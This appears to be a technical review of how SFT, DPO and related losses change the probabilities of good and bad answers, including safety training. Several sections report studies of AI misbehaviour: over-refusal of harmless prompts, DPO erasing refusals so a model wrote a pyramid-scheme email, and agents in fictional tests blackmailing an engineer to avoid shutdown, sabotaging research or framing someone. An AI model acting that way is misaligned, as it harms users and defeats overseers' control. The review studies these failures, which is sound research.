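| Chosen answer (the rejected one has "negative") | Shared words before the label | Shared words after it | Chosen answer's log-probability |
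|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 0 | 0 | Rose |
| "Positive sentiment" | 0 | 1 | Fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | 0 | 5 | Fell further |
| "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" | 3 | 5 | Did not rise |

The cosine similarity between the chosen and rejected gradients followed the same order. With one-word answers, it soon dropped below zero and stayed there. With a suffix, it was positive, and higher for the longer suffix. This fits the word-by-word gradient comparison described earlier.

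This is the best controlled of the similarity experiments, because the tweets, labels and model stayed the same throughout. But lengthening the suffix makes the answers longer as well as more alike, and the design can't separate the two effects. A control with a different suffix of the same length for each label would have separated them.

A bigger problem, noted earlier, is that the chosen answer became less likely in both suffix formats, although the gradients met Yuan and colleagues' condition for it to become more likely.

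The theorem about answers that differ by one word doesn't easily explain the short-suffix result either. If the model starts out undecided between the two labels, the chosen label gains 1 per unit of step size. A shared word after the label can reduce the chosen answer's gain by at most 0.5, and only when the word has a probability of 0.5 after the right label and zero after the wrong one. So a single shared word shouldn't turn a rise into a fall early in training. Later, once the model knows the label and the gain from it has almost vanished, a small loss could outweigh that gain, but then the gradients would have broken the condition.

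Other prompts may be part of the explanation. "Positive sentiment" is the chosen answer for happy tweets and the rejected answer for unhappy ones, and Razin and colleagues show that such contradictory pairs lower a chosen answer's probability further. A condition that covers only one pair at a time doesn't account for this. But contradictory pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the one-word format has them too, and its chosen answers became more likely.

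### Preferring one word to another

Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. In each of their prompts, they asked the model whether a certain statement is something it would say. They first ran one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts. For statements like "the ends justify the means", the training answer was chosen at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". For the other statements, it was "Yes" or a similar word. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, using different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step.

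| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Its change from start to step 100 | Tokens with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | No clear gain | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | "yes", "Yeah" |
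| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | No clear gain | None listed |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

These runs show that the chosen token's probability can fall without several of the causes proposed in 2024. It fell even with only one training example and one token per answer. It also fell in models that had skipped the SFT stage, by at least 0.10 in every case.

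Similarity of meaning didn't predict how far the chosen token's probability fell. The largest drop in the table came when "Yes" was chosen over "No", which are opposites. Similarity seems to matter more for where the probability went. It mostly moved to other spellings of the chosen word when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but some of it went to words that mean something else when the meanings were similar.

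The third column gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps of a run, not the change from start to finish. In four of the six rows, the chosen token ended up more probable than before DPO, so displacement had not occurred by step 100 under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the model before and after training. The results therefore conflict much less than they seem to with the sentiment task, where the one-word chosen answer became more probable.

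The shift to "Yes" was temporary too. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 in all eight usable runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the tokens with the largest gains, and " no", in lower case with a space in front, had gained 0.90. This is a different token from "No", but a reader would see it as the same answer. A developer who stopped after five steps, however, would have a model that often says "Yes" after being trained to say "No".

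The effect also varied across models. On Llama 3 8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the biggest gainers in only one of the five usable runs, and only at step 5. On Gemma-2B, words for "yes" were prominent in only a few runs with SFT, but "Yes" gained 0.40 by step 5 in seven of the ten runs without it.

The chosen token can lose probability during training and then regain it. In one set of runs, a base version of Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". By step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to " certain", and by step 100 it had returned to "Sure".

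In practice, how often the opposite answer becomes more likely depends on the model and on when training stops. Training for 100 steps on a single prompt is not realistic.

### Sorting real preference data by similarity

To find out which pairs cause problems in ordinary data, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by similarity in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, a dataset that includes human comparisons of chatbot answers. They took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from least to most similar. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO, which is only 16 updates at their batch size, and measured how the average log-probability of the chosen answers in that subset changed.

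They repeated this for three measures of similarity. The CHES score compares the summed hidden embeddings of the two answers. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that pairs with a low edit distance make chosen answers less likely. The third measure was the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings.

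Only the CHES score predicted how the probability of the chosen answers would change. On UltraFeedback, its ranking of the subsets matched the outcome perfectly for every model. The higher a subset's score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they became more likely. With the other two measures, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every subset, and the few drops were small. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

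The subset with the lowest edit distance was not the worst affected, which suggests that overlap in wording is not the main cause. The sentiment task shows, however, that shared words can make a difference.

One likely reason is that edit distance stays the same when the chosen and rejected answers are swapped, but the outcome of a DPO step depends on which of the two has the larger gradient. The inner product of the final embeddings is also unchanged by a swap. The CHES score can change, because it subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's summed embedding.

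Very high overlap can also make a pair harmless. Two identical answers have identical gradients, which cancel in DPO, so the pair has no effect. Damage therefore can't increase steadily with overlap, and the subset with the lowest edit distance may contain many pairs that barely change the model.

#### How answer length enters

The rejected answer tended to be longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. One of the top-scoring pairs for Llama 3 8B, on a word problem about birdhouses, has 210 tokens in the chosen answer and 425 in the rejected one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for OLMo-1B, describing an airplane seating chart, has 483 tokens in the chosen answer and 93 in the rejected one.

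An extreme case shows how strongly length could affect the score. Suppose every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1. With $n_+$ tokens in the chosen answer and $n_-$ in the rejected one, the score would be

$$\text{CHES} = n_+\,(n_- - n_+)$$

which depends on nothing but length. The birdhouse pair would score about +45,000 and the seating chart about −188,000. Real embeddings differ from one another, so length isn't the only influence on real scores.

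A ranking by length alone might therefore have done nearly as well. Razin and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison, and they used the length-normalised score only in a later experiment on refusals. This doesn't make the CHES result wrong, but it's unclear how much of the score's success comes from similarity. Length is itself a plausible cause of the fall, because a longer rejected answer tends to have a larger gradient.

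The subsets also differ in more than their scores. A subset full of short chosen answers may cover different topics or include answers from different models. Sorting existing data can't hold these constant the way the sentiment task did.

Wording matters in templated data, where the two answers have the same length and differ by one word. In natural data, a score built from the model's internal states predicts the damage far better than wording does, at least partly because it reflects which answer is longer. Shared text is therefore a concern when the pairs are maths solutions that differ in one step. For free-form chat answers, comparing lengths is a quick first check.

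### Keeping the difficult pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* that developers should use SFT on any pairs that do harm under DPO, rather than drop them. The margin in the title is the gap between the ratings that AI judges gave the two answers, not the gap in log-probability.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained with DPO on three subsets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The smaller the rating gap between the two answers, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. MixDPO, a two-stage method developed after this experiment, first runs DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, from largest to smallest. It then runs SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps.

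| Training of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES score | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES score | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| MixDPO, SFT on the pairs with the smallest rating gaps | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, SFT on about half of all pairs | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| MixDPO, difficulty judged by embedding distance | 19.1% | 8.8% |

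The gain is large, but it depends on using SFT sparingly. With about half the pairs in the SFT stage, the model did far worse than with plain DPO. MixDPO also scored lower than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge (16.6% versus 20.4%). A more informative comparison kept the DPO stage the same and varied what followed it. Finishing with SFT on the difficult pairs gave a better length-adjusted win rate than dropping those pairs or continuing with DPO.

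This is good evidence that the difficult pairs contain something useful, but weak evidence about similarity, because two answers can earn the same rating and have little in common. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with small rating gaps tended to be further apart according to a separate embedding model, which they attributed to that model's limits. When they used embedding distance to pick the difficult pairs, the length-adjusted advantage over DPO disappeared. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether the chosen answers became more or less likely.

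The remedy may be safe for these pairs because the two answers have similar ratings. SFT on the chosen answer can also make a similar rejected answer more likely, but this does little harm if the two are almost equally good. The remedy would be riskier for two answers that read alike but differ in one dangerous detail.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count two answers as close if their log-probabilities under the reference model differ by 3 or less, so that one is at most about 20 times as likely as the other. Dropping these pairs from DPO made little difference, with the length-adjusted win rate rising slightly for two Llama models and falling slightly for two Mistral models. They conclude that this gap is an imperfect sign of an ambiguous pair, which makes sense, since two equally likely answers may have no words in common.

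They also used the pairs they had set aside. Their method tries small random changes to the model's output layer and moves towards those that make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This improved the length-adjusted win rate of all four models, from 32.9% to 35.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In a check on one pair, the log-probabilities of both answers moved very slightly in the intended directions. The chosen answer's rose from −46.76 to at most −46.73, and the rejected answer's fell from −47.41 to as low as −47.53.

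### The same question under SFT

None of these experiments measures how similarity between the two answers affects the rejected answer's probability when a model trains only on chosen answers (SFT). The DPO results don't apply to SFT, because an opening shared by both answers cancels out in DPO but should raise the rejected answer's probability in SFT.

Ren and Sutherland's probe answers come closest to testing the effect of similarity alone, but they also differ in fluency, style and starting probability.

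A researcher could use the four sentiment formats to test this, by running SFT on the true labels alone and tracking how likely the wrong ones become. According to the lookup-table calculation, the wrong answer's probability should rise more, and for longer, when both answers begin with "It has a" than when each is a single word. Even a single wrong word might become more likely at first, if GPT-2 is initially more likely to continue the tweet with something other than a label.

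The experiment would need to track a label other than "negative", because "negative" is the correct label for many of the tweets and SFT would train the model on it directly. "Neutral" would work, since it is never a training answer in this dataset.

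## Suppressing harmful answers by showing good ones

The imitation experiments described so far tracked the probabilities of fixed answers. Studies of safety training instead count harmful replies, and they show that good examples can make these replies much rarer but can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Adding refusals to the training data

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, plus a varying number of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. With 500 to 1,000 of them, about 2–5% of the data, the models' replies became substantially less harmful, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

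After fine-tuning on good answers to ordinary requests, with no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. The training taught the model to do what users ask, which Bianchi and colleagues argue makes harmful content easier to obtain. This is plausible because an opening such as "Here is a list" suits both harmful and harmless requests. However, showing that fine-tuning caused the compliance would also require the same count for the pretrained model.

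The recipe still works on newer models. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts, 95% of replies from Qwen2.5-7B were safe, compared with 93% from Llama 3 8B and only 72% from the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

None of this contradicts the theory. A refusal and a harmful reply usually start with different tokens, so they share no opening that training could make more likely. Training on "I can't help with that" normally makes "Sure" less likely as the first token, except perhaps early in training if a third opening was the most likely.

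Refusals also benefit from repetition, because nearly every one trains the model to make the same choice right after a harmful request. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the first token largely determines whether the whole reply is safe, so this choice matters a great deal.

But these counts don't measure how unlikely harmful replies became. Bianchi and colleagues generated replies at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most likely tokens, and Lu and colleagues always took the most likely token. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.8 and a compliant one has 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would pick the compliant token one time in five, but sampling at 0.1 would pick it about once in a million times. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations can therefore do well on these tests once refusal is clearly more likely, even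 if the harmful reply still has a considerable probability.

### When the good answer looks like the bad one

Showing only good answers should suppress bad ones least when the two share most of their text. This is an inference from the token-by-token calculation, and no experiment has established it. Good and bad answers can overlap this much in computer code. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) gives the example of two programs that perform the same database query. The secure one passes the user's input to the database separately from the command, while the vulnerable one pastes it into the command. The programs can otherwise be identical.

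As in the Great Wall example, training on the secure program can also make the vulnerable one more likely. Suppose training raises the share of replies that start with the programs' shared opening from 1% to 20%. Among those replies, the share that continue with the secure program rises from 50% to 90%, and the rest continue with the vulnerable one. The vulnerable program then goes from 0.5% of all replies to 2%.

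Users may still get fewer vulnerable programs overall. If half of the model's other programs for this task have a similar flaw, both before and after training, the demonstration lowers the total share of flawed programs only slightly, from 50% to 42%. An equally large shift towards a refusal would have reduced harmful replies without making any of them more likely.

Code also lacks the repetition that helps with refusals. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes a dataset of 9,987 pairs of secure and insecure Python programs covering 431 categories of weakness, an average of 23 pairs per category. The tokens that determine whether a program is secure can appear anywhere in it. Factual statements may be harder still, because a true and a false statement may differ by a single word, and training a model to say that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon does little to teach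 it whether some other claim is true.

The researchers who built this dataset argue that standard fine-tuning suits secure coding poorly because it gives every token equal weight, which weakens the signal from the few that matter. This is reasonable, because all tokens share the network's parameters. Their loss compares only the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs, and adds an imitation term on the rest of the secure program. They report that it reduced security issues by 19–40% on four benchmarks. Without the imitation term, the models increasingly wrote code that couldn't run, which security analysers may count as secure.

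Ordinary SFT also helped, which limits what we can infer. The researchers had trained the models to describe the likely weakness and its fix before writing any code. Once a model has written that the input must stay separate from the command, the secure version is the natural continuation. The description may therefore settle the choice before the model reaches the token where the secure and insecure versions differ.

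Good examples are also harder to produce when they closely resemble bad ones. When GPT-4o wrote the programs meant to be secure for this dataset, 37.4% of them still had security issues. One round of corrections based on automatic checks reduced this to 12.7%. Further rounds produced overengineered code, which made the models trained on it less useful.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* trains one copy of a model on secure programs and another on vulnerable programs for the same tasks. One variant of the method subtracts the second copy's parameter changes from the first's to isolate the difference, then adds a multiple of the result to the original model. Changes common to both copies cancel, much as an opening shared by the good and bad answers cancels in DPO. But this requires bad examples as well as good ones.

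To test the inference directly, researchers could train a model on equal numbers of refusals and secure programs, then compare how much each kind of bad answer declined in log-probability and in sampled replies.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it more likely to refuse harmless ones, where a refusal is a bad answer. This effect, known as over-refusal, is what we would expect from Ren and Sutherland's curves, which show that the chosen answers to other training prompts kept gaining probability throughout SFT.

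When Bianchi and colleagues included 2,000 safety examples in the training mixture, their model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rose together during training. They then tried adding a stage before SFT that pushes the model's internal states for the two kinds of prompt further apart. The table gives results on two sets of lookalikes, XSTest and OR-Bench.

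| Model and training | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Lookalikes answered, XSTest | Lookalikes answered, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal examples | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extra stage first | 81% | 98% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal examples | 95% | 66% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra stage first | 94% | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal examples | 93% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, extra stage first | 91% | 93% | 85% |

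OR-Bench is a fairer test than XSTest because the extra training stage used the XSTest prompts. The gains on OR-Bench are also large, although an AI judge rated the two bigger models' answers slightly worse than before.

Refusals can become more likely well before a user would notice. During training, the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%. This figure is rough because it sums the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, and some phrases begin with others on the list, so some probability is counted more than once.

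To explain the spread, Lu and colleagues measured how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's output on another. The effect between harmful prompts and their lookalikes was strong throughout SFT. But like Ren and Sutherland, they measured only the size of the effect, not its direction.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured the direction. For a harmless prompt $x$, one SFT step on refusals of harmful prompts changes the preference for refusing by

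$$\Delta\big[\log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log \pi(\text{answer} \mid x)\big] \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}},\; g_{\text{harm}} \big\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities on the left, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the combined log-probability gradient of the refusals in the training data. If $g_{\text{harm}}$ has an inner product of 0.6 with the gradient for refusing and 0.2 with the gradient for answering, the preference moves towards refusal by 0.4 times the learning rate. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Chen and colleagues found that the training gradients were indeed more similar to those for refusing a lookalike than to those for answering it. The gradients of different harmful prompts also resembled each other closely, so their effects add up.

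To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues added harmless prompts that look harmful, with proper answers, to the SFT data. This raised the share of XSTest prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 66% to 74%, a surprisingly small gain given that those prompts were now in the training data. Chen and colleagues also train on answers to such prompts, but first remove the part of each answer's gradient that lies along the directions common to harmful prompts. Combined with a loss that separates the internal states, this improved over-refusal results by up to 14% relative to the next best method.

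#### The stock phrase at the start

The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safe replies. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, and XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

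| Safe replies in the training data | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct | Answered, XSTest | Answered, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Stock statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

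Dropping the stock statement nearly doubled the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered, but also made it slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

Moving the statement to the end also helped, although the model still trained on the same sentence. This is consistent with the first token being important. If every refusal begins with "Sorry", training on hundreds of prompts makes that token more likely at the start of replies to those prompts and similar ones. When a refusal begins with reasons instead, its first words depend more on the request.

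The 39% in the first row looks much worse than the 79% that Lu and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B on the same kind of prompt, but the two studies used slightly different models, and their training mixes and scoring also differed. Kim and Kim used one refusal for every four ordinary examples, while Lu and colleagues used one for every twenty. Kim and Kim also used an AI judge that counted overly cautious answers as refusals, while Lu and colleagues searched the replies for typical refusal words.

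Models that have already had safety training rely heavily on stock phrases. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct began half of its replies to 1,000 harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". Among its replies to harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared only about 1% of the time.

In a training experiment, a model learned within about 100 steps to give one fixed refusal to harmful prompts, including prompts it had not seen. It learned to give an unrelated sentence just as quickly, so fast learning of refusals does not show that the model connects them with the reasons for refusing. The fixed refusal also produced a larger gradient in the final layer than a reply written for the particular prompt, with a norm of 58.6 against 7.3. The fixed refusal was much less likely before training, so each step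 had more to change. That may be one reason fixed refusals spread so easily to other prompts, though Zhang and colleagues measured the gradients on only four prompts.

Refusals can also fade when a developer later fine-tunes the model on harmless data. After safety training with replies written for each prompt, Mistral 7B gave harmful replies to 10.5% of AdvBench prompts, the lowest rate among nine versions. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples raised that to 70.1%. The other eight versions ended between 73% and 87%, so better demonstrations slowed the loss but didn't come close to preventing it.

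All these percentages are averages, which can hide failures on particular prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead sets limits for each training prompt. The probability of a refusal must stay above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every safe one. It may be impossible to meet all the limits at once, so the method can relax them, with a penalty for doing so.

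### When preference training undid refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models solely to refuse, but the models ended up refusing too little.

The researchers used 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and another model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both replies were the same type, a reward model picked the better one. They trained each model for one epoch on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

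Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama had written two nearly identical refusals before training, but wrote the email afterward.

This is the "No" and "Never" problem with whole replies, since much of the lost probability went to replies that complied. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result, because the training didn't reward helpfulness. The answers in the pairs were also on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the model itself, so this kind of sampling doesn't protect against displacement.

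Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies. They added an imitation term to the loss, replaced the data with human-labelled pairs, or kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which compare the model's internal states for the two answers. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability and how refusals changed.

| Training | Chosen answers, Gemma | Chosen answers, Llama | Refusal rate |
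|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the imitation term |

All three remedies prevented the damage, and filtering increased refusals more than the imitation term did. Yet on Gemma, the chosen refusals lost almost as much log-probability in the filtered run as in the original run that went wrong. The lost probability presumably moved to other refusals in the filtered run and to compliance in the original run. A developer who watched only the chosen answers would have rejected filtering, the better remedy, and kept the imitation term.

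The comparison between the remedies is not entirely even. Keeping 5% of the roughly 370 training pairs leaves about 18, less than one batch of 32, so training made few updates and had less opportunity to do harm. This could help explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusals fall again. Training on a random subset of the same size would show how much the selection contributed. The run on human-labelled pairs is also harder to judge because it used a learning rate five times lower than the others.

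The scores picked out a sensible group of pairs. Same-type pairs, with two refusals or two non-refusals, tended to score higher than mixed pairs, and training on either kind of same-type pair alone also lowered refusal rates. A simpler rule would be to discard all same-type pairs. The human-labelled data already followed this rule, since each pair had one refusal and one compliant reply. Developers who build pairs from a model that already behaves well should expect many same-type pairs, because most of its replies will be good.

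### Which good examples carry over to new situations

Models can act harmfully even when nobody makes a harmful request. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that misbehaved while working as agents in fictional tests. For example, a model with a strong goal might discover that it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

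| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 0–1% |

In every transcript behind the 15% figure, the model passed up a chance to misbehave that closely resembled those in the tests. About 10,000 such examples removed only a third of the misbehaviour. To get the better transcripts, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about its values while it wrote its replies, then deleted them before training. The model acted well in both sets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the better set.

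Part of the reason may be text that good and bad transcripts share. An agent that reads its emails, lists its goals and weighs its options can write much the same analysis before a good decision as before a bad one. Ethical reasoning would make the good transcript differ earlier and in more places. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this idea, and it can't explain the last row of the table, where the training conversations hardly resembled the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Their own explanation is that the model learned why some actions are better than others.

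The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

Success on the test scenarios was also a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that wasn't trained on them.

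Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the training data. Almost all of the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

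These experiments measured what the models did, not how probable any particular answer was, so they can't show whether the plain demonstrations made some bad transcripts more likely while reducing misbehaviour overall. Most of the experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

The effect of a good example also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them all on the same good answers. The models could end up with different values.

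## Training methods that also penalise bad answers

Imitation gives a model no information about which alternatives are bad. Preference training does, but it often makes the good answer less likely too. Researchers have proposed many losses that try to keep this information without making the good answer less likely. Most of them change how strongly each training step affects the probabilities of the good and bad answers.

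In the earlier gradient example, the squared gradient norms were 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product was 5. With these values, SFT changes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers by +4 and +5 respectively, and DPO changes them by −1 and −4. To raise the chosen answer and lower the rejected one in this example, a loss must put between 1.25 and 1.8 times as much weight on the chosen answer as on the rejected one.

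### A penalty added to imitation

The forerunner of these methods is unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. It adds a term to the imitation loss for every unwanted token $u$, such as a word that the model has just used:

$$-\log\big(1 - s(u)\big)$$

where $s(u)$ is the token's probability. One step on this term lowers the unwanted token's logit by $\eta\, s(u)$. For a token with a probability of 0.05, that is 0.05 times the learning rate. A step that pushes down the token's log-probability directly, as DPO does, would lower the logit by 0.95 times the learning rate. So the unlikelihood penalty is strong only where the model is likely to write the unwanted token, and it avoids the hard push on unlikely tokens that causes squeezing.

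The drawback is that somebody has to specify the unwanted tokens. This is easy for repetition but harder for wrong answers, because whether a token such as "yes" is bad depends on the question.

Hong and colleagues built on this idea in ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses the rejected answer instead of a list of tokens. Write $P$ for an answer's typical probability per token, meaning the exponential of its average log-probability. Its odds are $P/(1-P)$, and $R$ is the chosen answer's odds divided by the rejected answer's. The loss is

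$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma(\log R)$$

ORPO needs no reference model and no separate SFT stage. A gradient step on the second term moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+R}\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_+}{1-P_+} - \frac{\nabla_\theta \log P_-}{1-P_-}\right)$$

The factor in front shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen answer. The denominators amplify the gradient more when an answer is likely, since the multiplier $1/(1-P)$ is about 1.1 for a typical token probability of 0.1 and 10 for a probability of 0.9. Hong and colleagues write that the denominators amplify the gradient when an answer is unlikely, which contradicts the formula.

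At the settings used in the ORPO paper, the penalty is small, so ORPO is closer to plain SFT than to DPO. If the typical token probabilities are 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and both answers have the same length, then $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used for the paper's Mistral models, gives a total weight of 1.08 on the chosen answer and 0.067 on the rejected one, a ratio of 16. In the gradient example, the chosen answer would still rise by 4.0 and the rejected one by 4.8, only slightly less than the rejected answer gains under plain SFT. Real gradients may overlap much less than the invented ones in that example, and the same weights could then lower the rejected answer.

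It did well on AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Base model | Training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | SFT | 0.1% |
| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 0.8% |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's own chat training | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ORPO | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr β (SFT, then DPO) | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO on a cleaned dataset | 12.2% |

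Only the Phi-2 rows compare methods that the same researchers ran, and their DPO baseline looks weak. When they applied SFT and then DPO to Llama 2 7B, they couldn't evaluate the resulting model's text. The Mistral rows are a better guide to what careful DPO can do, and the gap there is about one point. ORPO's main achievement in 2024 was to match a two-stage pipeline with a single stage of training.

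### Protecting the good answer under DPO

An alternative is to keep DPO and add something that keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling. The most common addition is the imitation term, which many papers call the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. As the margin grows, though, this term may also raise the rejected answer's probability.

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a floor instead. The extra term is active only while the chosen answer is less likely than it was in the reference model:

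$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}} - \lambda \max\Big(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

This is DPO above the floor, with equal weights on the two answers, but below the floor the ratio of the weights jumps to $1 + \lambda$.

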